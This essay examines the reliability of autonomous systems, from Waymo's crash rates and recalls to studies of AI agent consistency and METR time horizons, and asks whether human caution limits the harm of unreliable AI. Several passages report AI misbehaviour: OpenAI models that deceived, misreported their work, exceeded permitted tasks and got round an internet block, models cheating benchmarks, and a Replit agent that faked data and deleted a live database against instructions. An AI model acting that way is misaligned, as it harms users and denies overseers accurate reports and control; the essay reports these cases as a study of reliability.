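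Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles can also make a comparison misleading. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles is as good as they are, though it would look twice as bad compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo and IIHS both count vehicles.

The adjustments make a big difference in some cities. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest probably comes from location, since IIHS used the whole urban area around San Francisco and did not weight it towards the streets where Waymo drives. Waymo's reduction in the city is 90% by its own method and 76% by the IIHS method.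 Across all cities, the two methods give almost the same reduction (82% and 81%), but this is partly luck. Waymo also counts less serious injuries, which makes its rates about two and a half times as high as those of IIHS for both its own cars and human drivers, so the differences cancel out.

Another difficulty is that about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across several companies. Among fairly severe crashes, somebody was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Empty cars weaken the injury statistics, but they can't explain the whole record. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag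 crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries. The 68% figure from IIHS also includes crashes in which nobody was hurt.

The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues thought it reasonable to compare the cars with the way people actually drive, but noted that crashing less often than people do does not by itself make a car safe. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober and attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, has made a comparison with people in newer cars, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers, and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

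Much of the evidence still depends on what the companies choose to write. Jang used a language model to read the crash reports, and its output tended to follow the companies' version of events. In 26 crashes, the damage indicated that the self-driving vehicle had hit the other one, but the model identified only seven. The mileage in the IIHS study also came from Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles.

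Even so, methods with different weaknesses all put Waymo well ahead of the average driver. The finding applies to ordinary streets in a few American cities with little or no snow, and Teoh and colleagues warned that it might not hold in new places or for other companies.

### Deaths are still too rare to judge

None of Waymo's cars was in a fatal crash during the period that IIHS studied, but this is weak evidence that they are safer than human drivers. Human drivers on similar roads were in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time.

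When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. Ridership has since grown tenfold, which has greatly shortened that time. Over 271 million miles, a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would be in about six such crashes. But a fleet with a fifth of that rate would still have about a one-in-three chance of being in two or more, and even two would be slightly too many to rule out the human rate with 95% confidence. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to detect a significant difference, and it doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries.

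### Failures that the crash rates miss

In September 2025, these statistics did not show that Waymo's cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses. In the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. The Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars, and Atlanta schools recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing.

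NHTSA began an inquiry in October 2025. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating the software in all 2,895 affected cars on 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December. Most of the violations happened after the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the repair had worked. The NTSB was already conducting its own investigation, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

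Software may not have been the only cause. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary on a news aggregator, describes a case from January 2026 in which a car had stopped correctly behind a bus. A remote worker then mistakenly confirmed that no children were present, and the car drove on. Koopman had placed some hope in remote assistance, but it can also override a car's correct decision.

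The same summary covers the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when a fire cut the power and Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights. The cars blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service, and workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Other drivers can get round one car stalled at a broken light, but in a blackout cars all over a city face the same unusual problem at once.

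On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected water on a flooded road during heavy rain, slowed down and kept going, and the flood swept it into a creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). The company tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix (The Next Web, 2026, *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road*).

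Another recall followed a collision that May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. A Waymo car obeyed the officer's signal to stop. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and once the way ahead looked clear, the car drove off and hit another vehicle. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that Waymo found its software did not reliably keep to an officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. Uber's car in Tempe had a related flaw. It lost its record of Elaine Herzberg's movements whenever it changed its label for her.

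The software in these cars had detected the water, the officer and, in many cases, the bus, and had slowed or stopped. It then carried on when almost any adult would have known to wait. Better sensors would not fix this fault. It differs from the one in the Williston crash, where the car left no record of having identified the lorry.

The most serious failure for Waymo's business has been driving into closed freeway lanes. HeadTopics reports at least 13 incidents within five weeks in the spring of 2026, starting in Phoenix, in which cars entered closed construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving and then recalled more than 3,000 cars. Tiền Phong reports that eight cars drove into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, although cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles marked the closures. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed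 lanes on 9 November.

California then barred Waymo from freeways, and the company stopped using them in the rest of the country too, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* in The Straits Times. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for police signals. Each covered all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

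Almost none of this affects the crash rates. A car that passes a school bus without hitting a child or blocks a fire engine doesn't add to the count, and the comparison excludes freeways. The averages and the recalls can therefore both be accurate, and someone who knew only one of them would misjudge the cars. A worker in a closed lane relies on how the car behaves there, and 271 million miles on other streets can't establish that.

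A collision with a child is harder to classify. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica. The child suffered minor injuries. The car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to 6, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США*, and Waymo claimed that a human driver would have reacted more slowly and hit the child at about 14. That comparison covers only the braking. NHTSA is also examining whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, according to BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child*. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby and parked cars blocked the view, so a careful person might already have slowed down. Unlike driving into a flood, though, this is an accident that human drivers have too.

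### What nobody can say about Tesla

Public data don't allow the same comparison for Tesla. Its supervised systems, such as Autopilot, account for most of the driver-assistance crash reports that companies file. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. To check this, researchers would need to know how many miles drivers cover with the system switched on, and on which kinds of road. Even then, they would be measuring the software and the driver together. Crash reports don't include mistakes that drivers catch in time, even if the software makes them every day.

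In December 2023, Tesla also recalled about two million cars in the United States, using a software update to make Autopilot check drivers' attention more strictly. After further crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update was adequate.

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage data. It also found that companies had blacked out part or all of nearly every crash description. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no common standard for comparing companies' safety claims.

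Jang compared the types of crashes that driverless vehicles and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. Among vehicles that crashed, driverless ones were far less likely than human-driven ones to have rear-ended another vehicle. This comparison can't show how often driverless vehicles crash, and excluding the dominant operator left too few cases for a precise estimate. Until Tesla and others publish their mileage by place and type of operation, Waymo's record is evidence only about its own vehicles.

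### One fault and one repair for every car

Because Waymo's cars share their software, each recall covers thousands of them even when only one has had an accident.

Cars in a fleet also share repairs, which is an advantage over human drivers. NetChoice points out that decades of enforcement and advertising have only slightly reduced inattentive driving. Waymo updated 2,895 cars within about a month of the first school-bus inquiry. Because it owns the cars, the update didn't depend on owners responding to a recall letter. It also learns about a failure from the first car that has it, and can use the recording to test a repair before sending it to the others.

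A wrong repair also reaches every car, and it is hard to tell quickly whether a repair has worked. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes about once every five days. If those incidents were independent, a repair that did nothing would be followed by a week without incidents more than one time in five. For a rarer fault, the company might wait months before it could tell a successful repair from luck. In this case, the restrictions of 6 November failed within three days, and nobody was hurt.

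Waymo then took its whole fleet off the freeways within days, which no authority can do with human drivers. Its engineers were still working on a remedy when it filed the recall, but the cars were no longer driving on roads where they would meet closed lanes, which they had not learned to recognise.

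## Has greater capability made AI systems more reliable?

Developers of general-purpose agents have no unit like Waymo's miles and usually report the share of test tasks that an agent solves in one attempt. That share has risen quickly, but it doesn't measure whether the agent would solve the same tasks again or notice if it had failed.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured these things separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, a period of rapid progress in capability.

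### Four parts of reliability

The researchers took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and carmaking, where engineers have the same four concerns under different names.

| Part of reliability | What the researchers did | What they scored |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran every task five times | Whether the result, the actions and the cost stayed the same |
| Robustness | Reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail and changed data formats | Accuracy compared with ordinary conditions |
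| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100 | Whether its confidence matched its results |
| Safety | Had another language model search the records for broken rules | How often the agent broke rules, and how seriously |

The researchers used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that are easy for people but require an agent to browse the web, open files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

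To score consistency of results, they calculated for each task

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and then averaged over all the tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. Four successes out of five give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three out of five give 0.04.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their attempts. One solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time and scores 1 for consistency. The other succeeds in three runs out of five on every task and scores 0.04. The first agent's owner can learn which 40 tasks to give to someone else, but the second agent's owner has to check every result.

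An earlier version of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five counted the same as an even split. Its consistency figures are therefore too low. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's results page, explains the error and credits four readers with spotting it. The corrected scores are slightly too high because each task was run only five times. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 rather than 0.

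The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety is separate, and its score is

1 − (chance of breaking a rule × average severity).

If an agent handles 99 customers properly and deletes the hundredth customer's records, its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Including that score in the average would make a dangerous agent look better, so the researchers treat any decline in safety as a concern in its own right. Even when reported separately, 0.99 looks reassuring, so a buyer would also need to read the records of the worst cases.

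### Two years of progress

The models' accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but their overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

On the tracker's leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges are hard to compare because even the weakest model got most of the available reliability points. From the worst score to the best, the gap to a perfect score shrinks by about three-quarters for accuracy and by more than half for reliability. Reliability still lags by this measure, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

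The most accurate model scored 0.85 for consistency of results, which means it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly 16% to 23% of tasks. The least accurate model scored 0.80, mostly because it failed at the same tasks every time, so a high score can reflect repeated failure. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between attempts. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

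Some of this inconsistency may be worse in ordinary use. The researchers set the models' temperature to zero where they could. Temperature controls how random each word choice is, and developers who want the highest accuracy may need a higher setting.

Sensitivity to wording varied widely, with robustness scores from 0.76 to 0.96. A score of 0.84 means that a model which solves 75% of tasks in their original wording solves about 63% when they are reworded. The model with the highest score solved only half of the tasks. Most leading models coped well with reworded requests in customer service, where few actions are possible. Several did much worse on GAIA, perhaps because an agent that misreads a question slightly can run an entirely different web search. GPT-4o, another language model, wrote the reworded versions, which included typing errors and abbreviations, so some of the drop may come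 from instructions that lost a detail.

The agents did very well when their tools broke. Twelve of the 15 scored at least 0.95 for robustness to faults. However, the test was milder than its 20% fault rate implies. In the procedure that the researchers published, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees any error, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent therefore meets an error in only

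0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

of its calls. The researchers also warn that real systems change in ways that they did not test, such as a company reorganising its database.

### Knowing how often, but not when

A well-calibrated model succeeds about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Calibration scores on the leaderboard range from 0.36 for the least accurate model to 0.93 for one of the most accurate. But in customer service, every model was still badly overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved, slightly.

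A well-calibrated model may still be unable to identify its own mistakes. If an agent solves 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check. To measure how well agents could tell their successes from their failures, the researchers used AUROC, the score that Hendrycks and Gimpel had used for unfamiliar inputs. Here it is the chance that a task the agent solved has a higher confidence score than one it failed. Guessing gives 0.5. The highest score was 0.75, and the most accurate model scored only 0.54.

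In 2016, Amodei and colleagues called for systems that detect when they are doing badly. By this measure, the most capable model in the study could hardly do so, and on GAIA some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones. The test asked each model to state its confidence as a number, because ordinary customers cannot see the internal signals of the leading models. Methods that use those signals might do better.

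Newer models broke fewer rules. The four most accurate models followed every rule in 94% to 99% of tasks, while the four least accurate did so in 67% to 90%. The remaining violations were not clearly milder. The most common kind was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

These results cannot establish that serious violations are rare enough. Running 26 customer service tasks five times gives 130 attempts. Even if a model broke no rules in any of them, its true violation rate could be as high as 2.3%, by the reasoning that Kalra and Paddock applied to cars. At that rate, an airline handling 10,000 requests a day would face about 230 violations daily.

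### Would enough capability settle the matter?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. A model that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent, but current models are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks, and developers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

The answer slightly understates the objection in the case of consistency. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its consistency score cannot fall below (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, so higher accuracy will force agents to become more consistent well before they are perfect. But the best models in the study were at 80%, where agents can still be quite unpredictable.

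The objection does not hold for robustness, because a model that is highly accurate on a test with one wording can still do badly when the test is reworded. Similarly, ImageNet scores did not determine how well models would classify pixelated photographs.

The researchers acknowledge other limits to the study. They used only two sets of tasks, and for each they connected the models to tools through a single program, although a different program might have given different results. A language model judged safety. The choice of formulas was partly subjective, and the study left out deliberate attacks. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from an accessible file and from public websites, and they closed these routes before the final tests. As of the latest results, they had not tested any model newer than May 2026.

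### Longer tasks, four times out of five

METR's time horizons can also show whether reliability is improving. METR runs an agent six times on each software task, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task took skilled people. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

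| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, on METR's older tasks | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, on its newer tasks | At least 16 hours | About 3 hours |

Opus 4.5's time horizon at an 80% success rate was less than a tenth of its horizon at 50%. Under Ord's constant-failure-rate model, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes. Opus 4.5 evidently failed at short tasks more often than that model predicts.

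Still, the 80% horizon grew almost sevenfold between the two models, which METR added to its page less than five months apart. The change of tasks makes the comparison rough, but METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. This is the best evidence that greater capability brings greater reliability. The length of task an employer can give an agent and expect it to complete 80% of the time has grown about as fast as capability has.

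The 80% horizon doesn't contradict the Princeton results, because it measures average success over many tasks, not consistency on one. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Under the Princeton formula, those results would score between 0.67 and 0.81, within the range of the 15 models' scores. A 50% average success rate is due in large part to the agent succeeding consistently on some tasks and failing consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each.

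### How far to trust the horizons

METR's time-horizon measurements are imprecise. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, notes that the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes when METR added tasks. METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. A note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026) gives one main author's view that many people overstate the method's precision. Cheating by the models adds uncertainty.

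Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid gains in the 80% horizons of earlier models, which often fell in the easier range, are weaker evidence of progress than the more recent rise from 27 minutes to three hours, which lies almost entirely in the harder range.

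The 80% horizons may also be too long. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, but that difficulty varies greatly among tasks of the same length. Including this variation would shorten the 80% horizons by about a factor of ten, because hard tasks lower the horizon more than easy ones raise it. The same analysis puts the doubling time at about 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate, so the dispute is mainly about how long the horizons are, not how fast they are growing.

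Many uses require far more than 80% reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The existing data are little help in estimating it. For Opus 4.5, extending the curve through its 50% and 80% horizons gives about seven seconds, while Ord's formula, starting from the same 50% horizon, gives about four minutes.

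### Work that nobody can check automatically

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that software can score. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. It also expects time horizons to differ greatly between kinds of work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, progress on some abilities remained exponential but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people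 at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on code because a computer can check whether the code works, but they have no comparable check for a research idea.

Company data may show a similar gap. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that from June to October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Four months is a short period, and staff may give messier work to better models, which would hide some progress. But METR's tasks leave out much of the mess of real work, and an employer's tasks are probably more like OpenAI's.

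Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and rule-following improved because developers trained for them, but the companies' secrecy prevents outsiders from confirming this. Consistency may improve in the same way if developers start to score it. Agents can now finish longer tasks and are less likely to break rules, overestimate their general ability or collapse when a tool fails. They remain sensitive to wording and often give different results when they repeat the same task. Users can estimate better than before how many of a hundred tasks a recent agent will get wrong, but they still can't rely on the agent to identify which ones.

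## Does unreliability limit harm by limiting how far people rely on a system?

Someone who can't tell which of an agent's results are wrong can check all of them, or keep the agent away from important work. If people always did one or the other, unreliable systems would do little damage, because low exposure and low severity would offset the high failure rate in the formula for expected harm.

### The case for trusting people's caution

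In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case that unreliability limits harm by limiting reliance. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and argue that safety concerns already slow its adoption most where mistakes would do the most harm. Their earlier work listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these programs relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the technology behind modern language models.

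Brooks and Etzioni had considered existing systems too limited to be frightening. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will become far more capable, but expect institutions to keep unreliable systems out of positions where they could do great harm. Regulators can demand evidence before a product goes on sale, as the American Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. They can also act after an accident, as they did by introducing new automatic pauses in trading after the flash crash. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies also have their own reasons for caution, because badly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense".

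Organisations also try a system on minor work before they trust it with more. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to the thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paper clips. Suppose a robot told to get paper clips from the store as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paper clips. Its owner would shut it down and redesign it, so a machine that takes instructions this literally would never get to run a factory.

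In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra summarises a further part of the argument, which is that developers of products such as travel-booking agents have to wait for failures in real conditions to learn from, and customers may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

Self-driving cars are the best example in the essay. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence, while Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, pulled ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety contributed to these outcomes. They also explain that driving may be a favourable case because people can usually trace an injury to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. By contrast, researchers still dispute how much harm social media recommendation algorithms have done, and neither customers nor regulators have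 restrained social media companies much.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update of its most capable model, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and had sometimes misreported what it had done (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

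Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at complex tasks and less prone to stop before a job was finished, a fault OpenAI calls laziness. But it sometimes carried on without asking the user, and sometimes used outside tools or services when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this a trade-off. An agent that stops at every obstacle finishes little work but seldom oversteps its instructions. Training it to push through obstacles makes it more likely to finish the work, but also more likely to overstep.

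This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI gave up a planned product because it was unreliable, despite fierce competition and without an order from a regulator. However, OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time. Only three days earlier, it had disclosed that another of its agents had got round a block on internet access during training, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have made the same decision under less scrutiny.

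The restraint was also brief. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on the market, on most tests of whether it does what people intend. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. Misreporting was one of the reasons OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, and the comparison with GPT-6 does not show how much of that fault the company had repaired.

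A developer can also still run a model it has decided not to sell. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and no customer had relied on them. Keeping an unreliable model off the market protects the customers who would have used it, but third parties are still exposed to whatever it does during the company's own tests.

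### Unreliable systems in important jobs

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, complained that most discussion of AI's dangers assumes the products work. They started with a public list of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as judging from a face whether a person is a criminal. Others had engineering faults, or failed in use because of unfamiliar conditions or deliberate attacks. Sellers also exaggerated what some of the systems could do.

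Many of these systems had been making important decisions. A program called MIDAS wrongly accused more than 20,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's public transport authority tested facial recognition, got a reported error rate of 100%, and went ahead with the programme anyway.

A list of controversies can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out the systems that buyers rejected without publicity. It does show that neither markets nor governments reliably keep bad systems out of serious work. Raji and colleagues also point out that many programs used by public agencies are simple models built on hand-written rules. An agency that is as slow to adopt modern AI as Narayanan and Kapoor observed can therefore still seriously harm people with a crude program.

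The business argument for caution works best when whoever chooses the system is also harmed by its mistakes. Michigan chose MIDAS, but its mistakes harmed the people it accused. Landlords who use automated tenant screening lose little if it wrongly rejects a good applicant. After one such tool linked Davone Jackson to a false arrest record, he spent nearly a year in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies often neglect safety when others suffer the harm, and they look to regulation to correct this. Their case for calm is therefore weaker where regulators have not yet acted.

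Buyers also have to know that a system is unreliable before they can limit their use of it. Epic's sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals because it seemed accurate. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it got credit for spotting infections that doctors were already treating. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns that such faults may appear only in real use, and that misleading advertising could worsen the problem.

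People may keep relying on a system even when they know it is faulty. In July 2025 the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people create software by describing what they want. He complained in public that the agent covered up bugs with invented data, but he kept using it and told it to make no changes without permission. It then deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him he could not undo the deletion, but he recovered the data.

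The damage was small because the project was an experiment, as the argument from caution would predict. But Lemkin had protected the database only with an instruction, which the agent could ignore. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate live databases from development ones.

Figures on how many firms use agents support both sides. McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* surveyed almost 2,000 people in mid-2025. It found that 23% worked for organisations expanding their use of AI agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39% for organisations experimenting with them. In any single business function, such as IT or marketing, no more than about 10% reported expanding their use. Most firms were being careful, but a sizeable minority had gone beyond trials while agents were still making mistakes like the one Lemkin encountered.

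### Why people stop checking

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on gradual promotion, in which a system earns trust through a good record. People may give that record too much weight. A few hundred successes in a row cannot rule out rare errors, and sorting 300 invoices correctly is even weaker evidence of how an agent will handle a legal dispute.

Automation complacency is the decline in human checking that follows when an automated system is usually right. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that designers automate a job because they regard people as unreliable, but leave people the parts they could not automate, which often means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

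People are bad at monitoring automated systems and at taking over from them. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Skills also fade without practice, so experienced operators who have spent years monitoring a machine may no longer be good at the job when they have to take over. She concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

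In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported a possible case of fading skills at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths during colonoscopies. Doctors there found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22% of patients examined without it afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a change in the patients could explain part of the drop.

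Much of the evidence on attention comes from simulated cockpits. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for faults, and they had to catch any it missed. They caught far fewer when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between good and poor. When watching the gauges was their only job, they did well in either case.

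*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed this and later work. It concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that experts are as susceptible as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. The finding about practice counts against the common remedy of reminding staff to be careful.

How much work a machine takes over also matters. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) combined 18 experiments. With more automation, people did better in routine conditions but worse when the automation failed, and they understood less of what was happening. The harm was most likely when machines went from analysing information to choosing what to do. An agent that proposes a finished action and asks for approval is already choosing what to do, so it falls in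 the more dangerous group.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 2022) tested the effect of AI quality directly, whereas other experiments varied how much a system did or how steady it was. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and randomly assigned them a better or a worse AI adviser. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort, followed its advice more readily, and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

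People do not simply ignore an unreliable system, which further weakens the case that unreliability limits harm. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and found that people using an aid that was right less than about 70% of the time did worse than people with no aid.

Recent studies have found similar behaviour with language models. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with training in AI, six written cases and a chatbot's advice on each. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Despite their training and having time to think, those doctors took on some of the errors, and they scored about 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

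Lee and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and found that those more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. These are self-reports, and some of the respondents may have had good reason to be confident.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is based on people's behavior rather than their self-reports. New users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention. The figures do not show how many harmful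 actions got past either group.

### When the nearly reliable system is worse

A short calculation shows how much checking can change the result. If people catch some of a system's errors before they do harm, then

uncaught errors per use = (1 − reliability) × (1 − share of errors caught).

Suppose one system is 80% reliable, and its users, who know it is poor, catch 95% of its errors. Uncaught errors then occur in 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of uses. A better system is 99% reliable, but its users check it less carefully and catch only 10% of its errors. Uncaught errors then occur in 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9% of uses, almost as often as with the first system, even though the better system makes only a twentieth as many errors.

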